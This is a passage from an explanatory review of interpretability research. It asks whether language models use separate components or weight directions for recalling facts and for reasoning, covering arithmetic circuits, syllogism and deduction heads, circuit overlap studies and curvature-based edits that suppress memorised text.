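The explanation is incomplete because other researchers have observed grokking without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect that ordinary training also favours efficient circuits, but more weakly. They expect language models to behave less neatly because they have many circuits of varying efficiency, whereas modular addition has one clear way to memorise and a much more efficient rule.

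### How language models do ordinary arithmetic

Language models learn arithmetic from general text, and researchers give different accounts of how they do it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, using prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Patching showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last token, where MLP layers in the second half of the model then produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or roughly 1.5%, were enough to get most answers right.

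These neurons act like the key-value memories described in the previous section. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers is in a certain range. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a *bag of heuristics*, meaning many simple rules that each narrow down the answer.

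Such rules could together produce an exact answer. For example, if one neuron boosts answers from 150 to 180, a second boosts those from 140 to 165, and a third boosts those ending in 8, only 158 gets a boost from all three. Additive recall similarly produces "Italy" because several partial contributions overlap. A language model may therefore combine simple associations to carry out a skill as well as to recall a fact.

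Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to types of heuristic they had identified by eye. Switching off one type at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on prompts where the heuristic applied, and by less on other prompts. Sums the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than sums it got right, so the errors didn't come from having too few relevant heuristics. But the matching neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct number when the model was wrong.

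They also followed one model, Pythia-6.9B, through training. The heuristics built up gradually, and they found no competing mechanism that later disappeared, as memorised answers do in grokking. However, the model was already good at arithmetic at their first checkpoint, so they could have missed an earlier change.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something closer to the clock algorithm. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In their account, a model represents a number with nine values: its size, plus a cosine and a sine for each of four clocks, which have 2, 5, 10 and 100 hours. As the number grows, its position moves around each clock and along a line, so they call the shape a *helix*.

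To add 27 and 35 on the 10-hour clock, where they are at 252° and 180°, the angles are summed to get 72° after a full turn. This is the position of 2, the last digit of the answer. On the 100-hour clock, the two numbers are at 97.2° and 126°, which add up to 223.2°, the position of 62. The value for size can distinguish 62 from 162, which share the same position on each of the four clocks.

In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, most of the work happens in three stages at the last token:

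1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, bring in the helices for the two numbers.
2. MLP layers 14–18 build a helix for their sum.
3. MLP layers 19–27 use that helix to raise the score of the right answer.

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark used it to reconstruct a number's vector, then patched the reconstruction into a run with a different number. In GPT-J, this raised the right answer's score by up to 7.21, compared with up to 8.34 for the original vector and 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms. Removing the helix from the vector did about as much damage as removing the whole vector.

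Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate how the MLP layers turn two helices into one, the central step in their account. They suspect the layers use trigonometric identities. The evidence for a helix of the sum was weaker in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. The helix also explained some other tasks less well, such as dividing by 5 or multiplying by 1.5.

In both accounts, attention heads bring the numbers to the last token, MLP layers from the middle of the model onwards produce the answer, and a small fraction of neurons does most of the computation. Models also use repeating properties of numbers, such as whether a number is even, in both accounts. The accounts differ on whether later layers read a single representation of the sum or combine the outputs of many separate rules. Nikankin and colleagues regard earlier findings of clock-like features as part of a more complex mechanism.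 The two accounts may be compatible if heuristic neurons carry out the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't explain, but neither experiment tests this.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) gives a third account, in which the paths for addition include table-like features. If small memorised tables are part of a procedure that handles many different sums, arithmetic depends on both stored associations and calculation. This may matter for edits aimed at memorisation, such as the one by Merullo and colleagues that damaged arithmetic.

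The models' accuracy also suggests that they aren't following an exact rule. On the two-number sums, GPT-J scored 80.5%, Pythia-6.9B scored 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B scored 98.0%, and all three did worse with larger numbers. These results apply to models that answer immediately and treat a number such as 226 as one token. A model that splits numbers into digits needs extra steps and may use a different method.

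In GPT-J, Geva, Bastings and colleagues linked fact recall to early MLP layers, whereas middle and late MLP layers calculate sums. This rough comparison gives some support to the claim that facts and skills use different components, although late MLP layers also contribute to fact recall in other models.

### Drawing a conclusion from two premises

Logical inference can be tested with letters in place of words, which leaves no facts about the world to recall. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, gave GPT-2 Medium syllogisms such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", and checked whether it preferred "C" to "B". They found a circuit that starts with the wrong answer and then corrects it:

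1. Some attention heads notice that "all A are" appeared earlier and copy what followed, which was "B". This is induction, using a longer match than in the Zorbley example.
2. Other induction heads detect that "B" appears in both premises and gather this information.
3. A head in layer 11 uses it to lower the score of "B".
4. Later heads carry information about the letters to the last token, where "C" now wins.

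The circuit works by suppressing the repeated term. None of these steps represents the general principle that a logic textbook would use to explain the inference, which is that "all" carries over from one premise to the next.

Kim and colleagues found that ablating the circuit's heads lowered performance, and that the model performed as well as before with only those heads active. The circuit was therefore both necessary and sufficient, and it remained so when they replaced the letters with numbers or changed "All ... are" to "Each ... is".

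The circuit worked less well when the terms were real words instead of letters. It was still necessary, and it restored most of the model's performance when the premises were true, as in "All men are humans. All humans are mortal," but not when they were false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond." Changing the first term, which shouldn't affect the answer, reduced the model's preference for the right word by 0.66 on average when the terms were words and by almost nothing when they were letters. Kim and colleagues conclude that other heads add knowledge about the world and interfere with the inference. However, the effect varied greatly between examples.

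The circuit also carried over to some other forms of syllogism. Kim and colleagues tested all 15 forms that are valid whatever the terms refer to. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for the four forms on which the model scored at least 60%, all of which use only "all" and "some". On several forms with negative statements, the model scored below 10%. Larger models from two other families, Pythia and Llama, showed a similar pattern of suppression. Qwen models also suppressed the repeated term, but at a different position, the last token.

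### Following a chain of rules

Longer deductions require a model to choose what to do at each step. In *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) studied how four models with 4 to about 14 billion weights do this. Each prompt listed facts such as "K is true" and rules such as "If K then R", along with worked examples of how to reach a conclusion. The model then wrote out its own steps. Because the prompt supplies the facts, the task doesn't test recall.

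The models' predictions were least certain at three points: choosing a fact to use, deciding whether to combine it with another, and choosing a rule. For each, Nguyen and colleagues changed the relevant part of the prompt and used patching to find the attention heads that restored the original choice. Heads that read facts and rules were mostly in earlier layers than heads that made the choices. In Llama-3.1-8B, one head had an especially large effect on which rule the model chose.

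Switching off the most important heads for all three choices, about 3% of all heads, reduced the accuracy of individual reasoning steps to nearly zero. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did much less damage. Nguyen and colleagues had found the heads using letters, but removing them also disrupted reasoning on two established tests, ProntoQA and ProofWriter. One model, Phi-4, fell to 44.6% accuracy on ProntoQA, which has two possible answers, and 29.2% on ProofWriter, which has three. It still wrote out steps in the right format, but its final answers were no better than guesses. Both tests were converted to the same symbolic format, so the result shows that the heads work with new content but doesn't show whether they work with ordinary prose.

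Nguyen and colleagues also tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions covering general knowledge. Removing the heads for any one of the three choices did about as much damage as removing random heads. Removing all of them together did substantially more, although the paper's introduction describes the overall loss as slight. They take this to mean that the deduction heads also help with general knowledge. But a model also has to read and compare the options in a multiple-choice question, so the drop doesn't show that these heads store or retrieve facts. The researchers looked only at attention heads, and they didn't test whether deduction survives when the components needed for recall are removed.

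## Do recall and reasoning depend on different layers, heads and neurons?

The evidence that GPT-J handles fact recall and addition in different MLP layers comes from separate experiments with different prompts, so it can't show whether the model could lose one ability and keep the other. To find out, researchers have to damage different parts of the same model and test both abilities after each change.

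The result they are looking for is a *double dissociation*, a term from neuropsychology. If one patient can speak but can't understand speech, and another can understand it but can't speak, the two abilities probably depend on at least partly different areas of the brain. For a language model, invented accuracies might look like this:

| Components switched off | Recall | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
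| None | 90% | 90% |
| Set A | 70% | 89% |
| Set B | 88% | 71% |
| Random set of the same size | 88% | 88% |

Removing set B tests whether recall is simply more fragile than reasoning, and removing the random set tests whether losing any group of that many components would do the same damage. The model still recalls 70% of the facts after set A is removed, so other components must also support recall, and reasoning may use them too. A double dissociation shows that each ability needs something the other doesn't, but the two could still share most of the model.

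### Switching off recall, then reasoning

Fartale and colleagues set out to test whether recall and reasoning can each be disabled without impairing the other. They used patching and ablation on Qwen and Llama models, with controlled datasets of synthetic linguistic puzzles. According to their abstract, disabling "recall circuits" reduced accuracy on fact retrieval by up to 15% and left reasoning intact, while disabling "reasoning circuits" reduced accuracy on multi-step inference by a similar amount. They call this the first causal evidence that the two abilities rely on separable but interacting circuits.

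This has the form of a double dissociation, but the effect is modest, and the "up to 15%" is the largest drop. With an effect this small, the number of questions matters a great deal. If accuracy is around 80%, two independent measurements can differ by 11 percentage points through chance alone with 100 questions, and by about 3.5 points with 1,000. The abstract doesn't give the number of questions or mention a comparison with random components.

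The paper's versions also differ on what the experiments established. In one, Fartale and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and used only geography facts with simple two-step reasoning. They call the results of switching off attention heads inconclusive and leave causal tests and other models to future work. Until someone repeats the ablations with a stated sample size and random controls, the 15% result is best treated as preliminary.

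The neuron-level evidence is weaker still. In the single-model version, nearly a third of the model's 530,432 MLP neurons fired differently on recall and reasoning prompts, including 63% of those in layer 4. The 50 most selective neurons favored the same type of prompt in all five subsets of the data. But the abstract describes the neuron effects as less robust than those for layers and heads, and firing patterns show only correlation. Reasoning prompts also include premises before the question, so a neuron that responds to longer prompts would look like a reasoning neuron in every subset.

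In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of this problem in the same model. They gave it questions from 24 benchmarks and measured the share of near-zero values in each layer's output at the last token. The benchmarks differed noticeably in the lower layers. Ending every question with "Answer:" shrank the differences and changed the order of the benchmarks considerably (the rank correlation with the original order was 0.37). Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks did not differ significantly before or after the change.

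Wang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the right multiple-choice option from a model's vectors before it answered, and found that they worked better on tests of knowledge than on tests of reasoning. For Qwen, the best classifier beat the baseline of always guessing the most common option by 69 percentage points on SciQ, a science test, and by 22 on a biomedical test. It beat the baseline by only 18 points on a logic test and 11 on a mathematics test. Across the three models tested, the classifiers still did better on the knowledge tests when the researchers swapped the prompt templates. But this could be a difference in timing, because if a model has to write out several steps to solve a problem, the answer can't be in its vectors before it starts. The researchers didn't switch off any part of the models, and they claim only an association.

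### Counting shared connections

Another approach is to find circuits for many tasks and measure how much the circuits overlap. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) does this for ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion weights. The researchers took their question from neuroscience, asking whether models separate getting the form of language right, as in making verbs agree, from using language to reason or convey knowledge. Their tasks include recalling a country's capital and completing "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18" with a later year, so the results also bear on recall and reasoning.

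They used 500 examples per task to estimate how much each connection between components mattered. The circuit was the smallest set of top-ranked connections that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance when every other connection carried activations from a different prompt. They then compared each pair of circuits by dividing the number of shared connections by the number found in either circuit:

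$$\text{overlap}(C_1, C_2) = \frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{|C_1 \cup C_2|}.$$

The median overlap was 0.11. Two random circuits that each used 2% of the connections would overlap by about 0.01, so real circuits share far more than expected by chance, but most of their connections are different. The circuits for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, which are almost the same task, overlapped by 0.43.

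The low overlap between recall and reasoning does not by itself show that they use separate machinery, because overlap was also low between tasks of the same kind. The median was 0.15 for two tasks about linguistic form, 0.11 for two tasks about reasoning or knowledge, and 0.11 for one task of each kind. Differences in circuit size also lower the measure. The circuit for verb agreement used 0.71% of the connections on average, and the circuit for recalling the colours of objects in the prompt used 3.00%. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, their overlap would be only about 0.24.

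The parts the circuits shared were mostly MLP layers. Every circuit contained all of the model's MLP layers, and most of the connections common to all tasks ran from one MLP layer to another. This complicates the idea that MLP layers hold facts while attention heads do the reasoning. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* supports a version of that idea in a controlled synthetic setting, where MLP layers tended to learn simple associations, such as which word follows which, and attention layers mostly handled reasoning from the prompt. But a task can still need both kinds of layer even if they learn different things, and the studies of arithmetic found that MLP layers also carry out calculations.

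Hanna and colleagues got a different result when they ran each circuit on the other tasks. On their scale, 1 means a circuit performs as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the model given the wrong prompt. The median score was 0.11 when they ran circuits for tasks about form on other tasks about form, and 0.14 when they did the same with tasks about reasoning or knowledge. When they ran circuits from one group on tasks from the other, the medians were only 0.01 and 0.05. All the scores are low, but circuits did better within their own group.

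Whether fact recall grouped with grammar depended on how the researchers compared circuits. When they grouped tasks by how well each task's circuit performed the others, the two capital-city tasks formed their own cluster, apart from both the grammar and reasoning tasks. When they grouped tasks by how much of one circuit another contained, the capital-city tasks loosely joined the grammar tasks. The overlap measure counts every connection equally, whereas the performance measure gives more weight to the connections that affect the answer most. In the journal version, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026) conclude from the performance scores that tasks about form share a set of mechanisms, even though none of the overlap counts showed a single region for them.

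### Circuits that damage every task

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested what a model loses without a circuit, which neither of these measures shows. They switched off each task's circuit, then tested the model on that task and the others. They used five models with up to 4 billion weights and six tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions, working out who received an object in a short story, finding a colour in a passage, answering easy science exam questions, and answering hard ones.

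For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of attention heads and MLP layers with the largest estimated effect. The task's circuit consisted of those selected in at least half of the examples. They then measured accuracy on 200 new examples with the circuit switched off. They repeated the procedure with individual neurons instead, and with two methods of estimating effects, EAP-IG and RelP.

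A circuit is *consistent* if it covers most of what the model uses on each example. It is *specific* if switching it off harms its task more than switching off other tasks' circuits does. For instance, if the model's score on addition falls by 60 points when the addition circuit is switched off, and by an average of 40 points when another task's circuit is switched off, the gap is 20 points.

| | Heads and MLP layers | Neurons |
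|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that the task's circuit covers (median, EAP-IG) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Same, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap (EAP-IG) | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Same, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLP layers were consistent but barely specific to their tasks. Switching off a circuit usually did more damage than switching off a random set of the same size and composition, so its components were important, but to almost every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. A researcher who tested only one task could easily have mistaken these components for ones specific to that task.

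Addition was an exception. Li and Subramani narrowed each circuit to the components selected in every example, then switched off those that addition did not share with another task. Addition lost 95% of its accuracy, compared with 25% for the other tasks on average. So at least one skill relies heavily on whole components that matter less for other tasks.

Neurons showed the opposite pattern, with specific but inconsistent circuits. The heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found would produce this pattern, because a neuron that responds to answers between 150 and 180 is useful only for sums in that range. But this specificity doesn't support a division between recall and reasoning in particular, because nearly every pair of tasks used different neurons, including pairs of reasoning tasks. The main exception was the two sets of science questions, which come from the same benchmark.

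None of the six tasks is a plain test of recall, either. The science questions come closest, but the method may have missed the components that recall the scientific facts. Li and Subramani estimated a component's effect by comparing its activations on each question before and after reordering the answer options. A component that supplies the relevant fact might activate almost identically in both cases, so its estimated effect would be small. The resulting circuit could mostly reflect how the model finds the letter of the right answer.

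### Why the overlap figures disagree

In Li and Subramani's experiments, the circuits that EAP-IG found for two tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, about five times the median that Hanna and colleagues reported. Part of the difference is that Li and Subramani counted shared components, while Hanna and colleagues counted shared connections. Two tasks can use the same MLP layers but depend on different connections into and out of them, so their circuits may share many components but few connections.

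This can't be the whole explanation, because Hanna and colleagues also found low overlap between most tasks when they counted components. The rule for selecting components matters too. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which only 26 are MLP layers. A circuit containing a tenth of the components has about 23, and under EAP-IG more than 90% of the components in the Gemma circuits were MLP layers. Two circuits that each draw nearly all of their 23 components from the same 26 layers must share most of them. The overlap figure therefore partly reflects the chosen circuit size. The ablations are better evidence of sharing, because they show that other tasks need those layers.

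The method used to find a circuit can affect the result more than the task does. For the same task, EAP-IG and RelP found component circuits that overlapped by only 0.23, less than the overlap between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. A comparison between a recall circuit and a reasoning circuit is therefore more reliable when both are found with the same method and a second method gives a similar answer.

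### Memorising a wrong answer with the help of the rule

Two circuits might also overlap because one ability uses the other's results. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, tested this by giving small transformers a rule to learn and some exceptions to memorise. One model learned to add four-digit numbers from 40,000 examples. In 5% of them, the researchers replaced the correct sum with a random number that differed from it in every digit. A typical exception was 3012 + 2473 = 7143, instead of 5485.

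The model learned the rule first. After about 4,000 training steps, it gave the correct first digit for nearly all the mislabelled examples, although it had never seen their correct answers. It began to memorise the wrong answers only after step 5,000. In grokking, memorisation comes first. By the end of training, the model reproduced the wrong answers almost perfectly and still solved new sums.

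Du and colleagues then ran intermediate vectors through the output table, as Geva and colleagues did for "Iron Man". On the examples with wrong labels, the vectors at layer 2 pointed to the correct first digit about 50% of the time and the memorised one about 10% of the time. By layer 3, these figures were roughly 0% and 100%. The model still worked out the right answer, then replaced it with the memorised one.

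A second task allowed a more direct test. A model learned facts such as "Adam's mentor is Drew" and "Drew has a crush on Helen", and then answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" Again, 5% of the training questions had wrong answers. The model needs to identify Drew as the link between the two facts to apply the rule, but it could repeat a memorised wrong answer just by associating the whole question with a name.

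When the researchers removed the information identifying Drew from the model's vectors, the model became worse at both repeating memorised answers and answering new questions correctly. The drop was smaller for memorised answers but still substantial, especially at layer 2. The circuit for applying the rule also appeared to be part of the circuit for the memorised answers, so disabling the skill in this model would damage some of the memories too.

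It is unclear how far this applies to ordinary facts. A wrong sum is an exception to a rule the model already computes, so the model can build the exception on top of that calculation. There is no similar calculation for an athlete's sport. The "reasoning" in the second task also consists largely of recalling two stored facts in order, so some of the overlap may be between two kinds of recall. The experiment shows that memorisation can depend on a skill's circuit, and gives a reason to expect this wherever a fact contradicts a rule.

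### A direction that shifts the model towards reasoning

The strongest sign of a general difference between recall and reasoning comes from the residual stream. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared the vectors that four families of models produce at the last token of a question. They averaged the vectors for questions that mainly require reasoning, such as school mathematics problems, and subtracted the average for questions that mainly require memory:

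$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{h}_{\text{recall}}.$$

This gave one direction per layer. In the middle layers, that direction separated recall questions from reasoning questions in six datasets, across different subjects, formats and languages. Programming problems, which need both recall and reasoning, fell near the boundary.

A question's position along this direction also correlated with GPT-4o's rating of how much reasoning the question needed, with a rank correlation of 0.84 for Llama3-8B and 0.75 for Mistral-7B. Some correlation was to be expected, because Hong and colleagues had used the same ratings to sort some of the questions from which they calculated the direction.

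They then added a multiple of $r$ to the model's vectors while it was answering, pushing reasoning questions further towards the reasoning side and memory questions further towards the memory side. They tuned the strength of the push on separate questions. Accuracy improved on both kinds of question, so the direction affects how well the model answers as well as reflecting the kind of question.

This doesn't show that facts and skills occupy different components. The direction belongs to the activations, and every later head and MLP layer can read it. In the notation used for key-value memories, adding $\alpha r$ to the input changes the activity of neuron $i$ from $g(x \cdot k_i)$ to

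$$g(x \cdot k_i + \alpha\, r \cdot k_i).$$

The weights $k_i$ and the vector that the neuron adds when it is active are the same in both modes. A single layer can therefore behave differently in the two modes without containing a separate store for each.

The direction might instead activate one set of components for recall and another for reasoning. Steering alone can't distinguish these possibilities, because either would change the answers. A researcher would have to steer the model toward recall and then toward reasoning, switch off the same components in each case, and check whether different ones affected the answers.

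### How much separation the components show

The evidence supports at most a partial separation between the whole components used for recall and those used for reasoning. MLP layers throughout the model are used for very different tasks, and switching them off tends to damage both recall and reasoning. Some smaller sets of components do matter much more for one skill, such as those particular to addition and the deduction heads that Nguyen and colleagues identified. But the claim that recall and reasoning in general use different sets of components depends mainly on preliminary ablations by Fartale and colleagues.

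A convincing test would need several recall tasks and several reasoning tasks. Almost any two tasks differ in some way, so comparing just one of each can produce a double dissociation unrelated to recall or reasoning. If a set of components specializes in recall, switching it off should harm recall of capitals, athletes' sports and company owners more than it harms addition, deduction and copying. Li and Subramani used the right kind of cross-task comparison but had no plain recall task, while Fartale and colleagues compared recall with reasoning but used a narrow set of questions. A negative result would apply only to whole components, because two abilities can share an MLP layer but use different directions in its weights.

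## Do facts and skills use different directions in the same weights?

To test whether facts and skills use different directions in the same weights, researchers have to split a weight matrix into simple pieces and remove some of them. They can split a matrix in countless ways, so they need a reason to choose one and a rule for what to remove. Merullo and colleagues at the AI company Goodfire used loss curvature to choose the split and to decide which pieces to remove.

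### Sharp for one example, flat on average

A model's *loss* is its error on a piece of text, which is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. If training has levelled off, moving the weights a small distance $\epsilon$ in a direction $d$ raises the loss by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon^2\, d^\top H d,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The number $d^\top H d$ is the curvature in that direction. When it is large, a small change does a lot of damage.

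A single memorised passage tends to have sharp curvature because reproducing its exact wording depends on a precise combination of weights, and a slight change to them can break the recitation. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in image generators. When a model began to memorise its training images, the images it copied had higher curvature than those it didn't.

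Merullo and colleagues looked for memorised text in the flattest directions, because they averaged the curvature over a large sample of text. Suppose the sample has 1,000 passages. One direction supports a skill that every passage uses, and has a curvature of 1 for each of them, so its average is 1. Another direction supports a single memorised passage, and has a curvature of 100 for that passage and 0 for the other 999, so its average is 0.1. The memorised direction is 100 times as sharp as the shared one for its own passage, but only a tenth as sharp on average.

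Averaging makes anything that a model rarely uses look flat, whether or not the model memorised it. Even a general rule would look flat if the model needed it for only one passage in 1,000.

### Estimating the curvature of a weight matrix

The full curvature matrix is too large to compute for a language model. A weight matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million weights, so its curvature matrix would have a trillion entries. *Kronecker-factored approximate curvature*, or K-FAC, replaces it with two matrices of a million entries each:

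$$F \approx G \otimes A, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[a a^\top], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[g g^\top].$$

Here $F$ is the *Fisher information matrix*, which measures how much the model's predictions change when the weights change. It is used in place of $H$. The vector $a$ is the input to the weight matrix, and the vector $g$ gives the sensitivity of the loss to each number in the matrix's output. The symbol $\otimes$ means that every entry of $G$ multiplies a full copy of $A$.

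A piece $u v^\top$ responds to pattern $v$ and adds pattern $u$. It matters for a token only if the input contains $v$ and the loss is sensitive to $u$, so its curvature is the average of $(u \cdot g)^2 (v \cdot a)^2$ over all tokens. K-FAC averages the two factors separately and multiplies the results. If $u$ is an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ (a direction that $G$ stretches by $\lambda$ without turning), the first average is $\lambda$. If $v$ is an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\mu$, the second average is $\mu$, so the estimated curvature is $\lambda\mu$.

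Merullo and colleagues collected $a$ and $g$ from about 20 million tokens of training text. They calculated $g$ using tokens sampled from the model's own predictions, so this step needed no labels for memorised passages.

K-FAC multiplies two separate averages, which can make memories look flatter than they are. If one passage in 1,000 uses both patterns at strength 1 and no other passage uses either, the true average is 1/1,000, but K-FAC gives 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. This error would push memorised pieces further down the ranking.

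### Removing the flattest pieces

The edit has four steps:

1. Write the weight matrix as $W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top$, where $C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j$ is the strength of each piece.
2. Give each piece the score $\lambda_i \mu_j$.
3. Keep pieces in order of score, from the highest down, until they account for a chosen share $\rho$ of the total.
4. Set the strength of every other piece to zero.

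For example, suppose that $G$ has eigenvalues 4 and 1, and $A$ has eigenvalues 3 and 1. The four pieces have these scores:

| | $v_1$ ($\mu = 3$) | $v_2$ ($\mu = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ ($\lambda = 4$) | **12** | **4** |
| $u_2$ ($\lambda = 1$) | 3 | 1 |

The scores total 20. With $\rho = 0.8$, the scores of the kept pieces must add up to at least 16, so the edit keeps the two in bold and removes the others. The layer can still respond to both input patterns, but it can no longer add $u_2$ to its output. With $\rho = 0.95$, the edit would remove only the piece that scored 1.

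The ranking doesn't depend on the strengths $C_{ij}$, so the edit can remove a very strong piece if ordinary text rarely uses it. A standard alternative, *singular value decomposition* (SVD), divides the matrix into pieces using only the matrix's weights. Truncating an SVD removes the weakest pieces, regardless of how much any text depends on them.

### What the edited model stops reciting

Merullo and colleagues ran their main experiments on OLMo-2 7B, a language model with published training data. They edited three of its 32 layers (23, 24 and 25) with $\rho = 0.6$, changing the two matrices in each that carry vectors into the wide layer of neurons.

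They then gave the model the first 64 tokens of passages it had memorised and checked whether it reproduced the next 48 exactly. In a harder test, they checked the last eight tokens of 512 famous quotations, which they had not used to choose the settings.

They compared the edit with SVD and with BalancedSubnet, a method that learns which individual MLP weights to switch off. It starts with a list of memorised passages and selects weights to raise the loss on them while keeping it low on other text.

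| OLMo-2 7B | Original | Curvature edit | SVD | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Training passages recited at least three-quarters correctly | 100% | 8.8% | 6.8% | 11.0% |
| Quotations recited exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 17.5% | 60.0% |
| Quotations recited at least three-quarters correctly | 100% | 23.8% | 30.4% | 79.0% |
| Perplexity on ordinary text | 19.04 | 22.84 | 22.49 | 23.59 |

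*Perplexity* measures a model's uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 19 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 19 equally likely tokens. The curvature edit raised perplexity by 20%, which means the model became substantially worse at predicting text.

All three methods suppressed most of the training passages, but the model still recited 60% of the quotations after BalancedSubnet. When BalancedSubnet suppressed a passage, the model often produced strings such as "measure measure measure", while after the curvature edit it usually wrote readable text. BalancedSubnet better preserved the model's ranking of likely next tokens, scoring 0.97 compared with 0.91 for the curvature edit, where 1 means no change.

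The edit didn't remove every well-known text. In sample outputs, the edited model still continued the opening of the United States Constitution correctly. After "Double, double toil and trouble", it repeated "toil and trouble" instead of moving on to the next line of *Macbeth*. Changing the positions of the prompts also raised the average length of text that the model reproduced exactly from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have erased the memories, which may return after further training.

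### Facts and arithmetic suffer, logic mostly doesn't

Merullo and colleagues then tested what else the model had lost:

| Type of task | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, offers the closest comparison between recalling an answer and reading it in a text. The edit lowered the model's score from 78.0% to 64.8% without a source text, and from 76.0% to 72.0% with the relevant Wikipedia page in the prompt. It therefore did more damage when the model had to recall the answer from its weights.

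Accuracy fell most on rarer kinds of fact. It dropped by 78% relative to the original model on the chief executives of companies, but hardly changed on countries' largest cities and bands' lead singers. The ordering from rare to common is approximate because it came from an earlier model with different training data. Still, the effect varied widely between kinds of fact.

After the edit, the model often still used the right method for math problems but got the calculation wrong. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both the original and edited models correctly worked out that Charleston has 80 sheep and Toulouse has 160, and wrote the total as 20 + 80 + 160. The original model then answered 260, while the edited one answered 220.

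The model's score also fell from 62.4% to 39.6% on counting objects in a list, and from 29.2% to 11.6% on multi-step arithmetic. Its score on computer science questions rose slightly, from 26.1% to 26.3%.

The gains in logic are less convincing than the losses in arithmetic. The largest gain was in evaluating expressions such as "False or not True", where the score rose from 76.4% to 81.2%, or 12 more correct answers out of 250. In one of these answers, which Merullo and colleagues give as an example of improved reasoning, the edited model wrongly evaluates "False or not True" as true in its working but still reaches the right final answer. On puzzles about the order of objects, the score rose by 4.4 percentage points with three objects and fell by 2.4 with seven. It is safer to conclude that the edit left the model's logic roughly intact than that it improved it.

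### Are facts and arithmetic just fragile?

The edit lowered recall but not logic, which is only half of a double dissociation. No one has shown that removing a different group of pieces from these layers impairs logic without lowering recall, so closed-book question answering and arithmetic might simply be the first abilities to fail when a model is damaged.

BalancedSubnet provides a partial check, because it raised perplexity slightly more than the curvature edit did:

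| Test | Original | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book facts (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 77.9% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Putting words in alphabetical order | 13.6% | 13.6% | 0.4% |
| Choosing the right order of adjectives | 77.2% | 72.8% | 58.8% |

Which abilities an edit damages most depends on which weights it removes. BalancedSubnet did more harm to word and adjective order than to facts and arithmetic, so facts and arithmetic are not the most fragile abilities in general.

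Merullo and colleagues also measured how strongly different texts activated the input patterns of the pieces. At layer 22, memorised passages activated the flattest half of the pieces about 23% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the sharpest tenth 26% more strongly than memorised passages did. In the layers they edited, two-digit sums and closed-book questions behaved more like memorised text, and logical expressions and open-book questions behaved more like ordinary text. The tasks that got worse were the ones that relied more on the removed pieces, which must be true if facts and skills use different directions. But the comparison covered only a few tasks and used only the input patterns $v$, not the output patterns $u$.

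### Wrong labels in a vision model

Image classification gives a clearer test than language, where it is hard to say what a model should produce instead of a memorised passage. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which applies the transformer design to patches of an image, on a set of photographs in which 10% had random labels. The model could learn the random labels only by memorising them, but each photograph still had a correct label to recover.

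| | Original | Curvature edit | SVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised wrong labels repeated | 81.6% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Correct labels given for the same photographs | 10.5% | 66.5% | 58.9% |
| Accuracy on new photographs | 67.0% | 71.7% | 67.8% |

After the edit, the model usually correctly identified the photographs it had learned to mislabel. It therefore still had the skill to recognise them, but the memorised labels had been overriding that skill, much as in the addition model that Du and colleagues trained.

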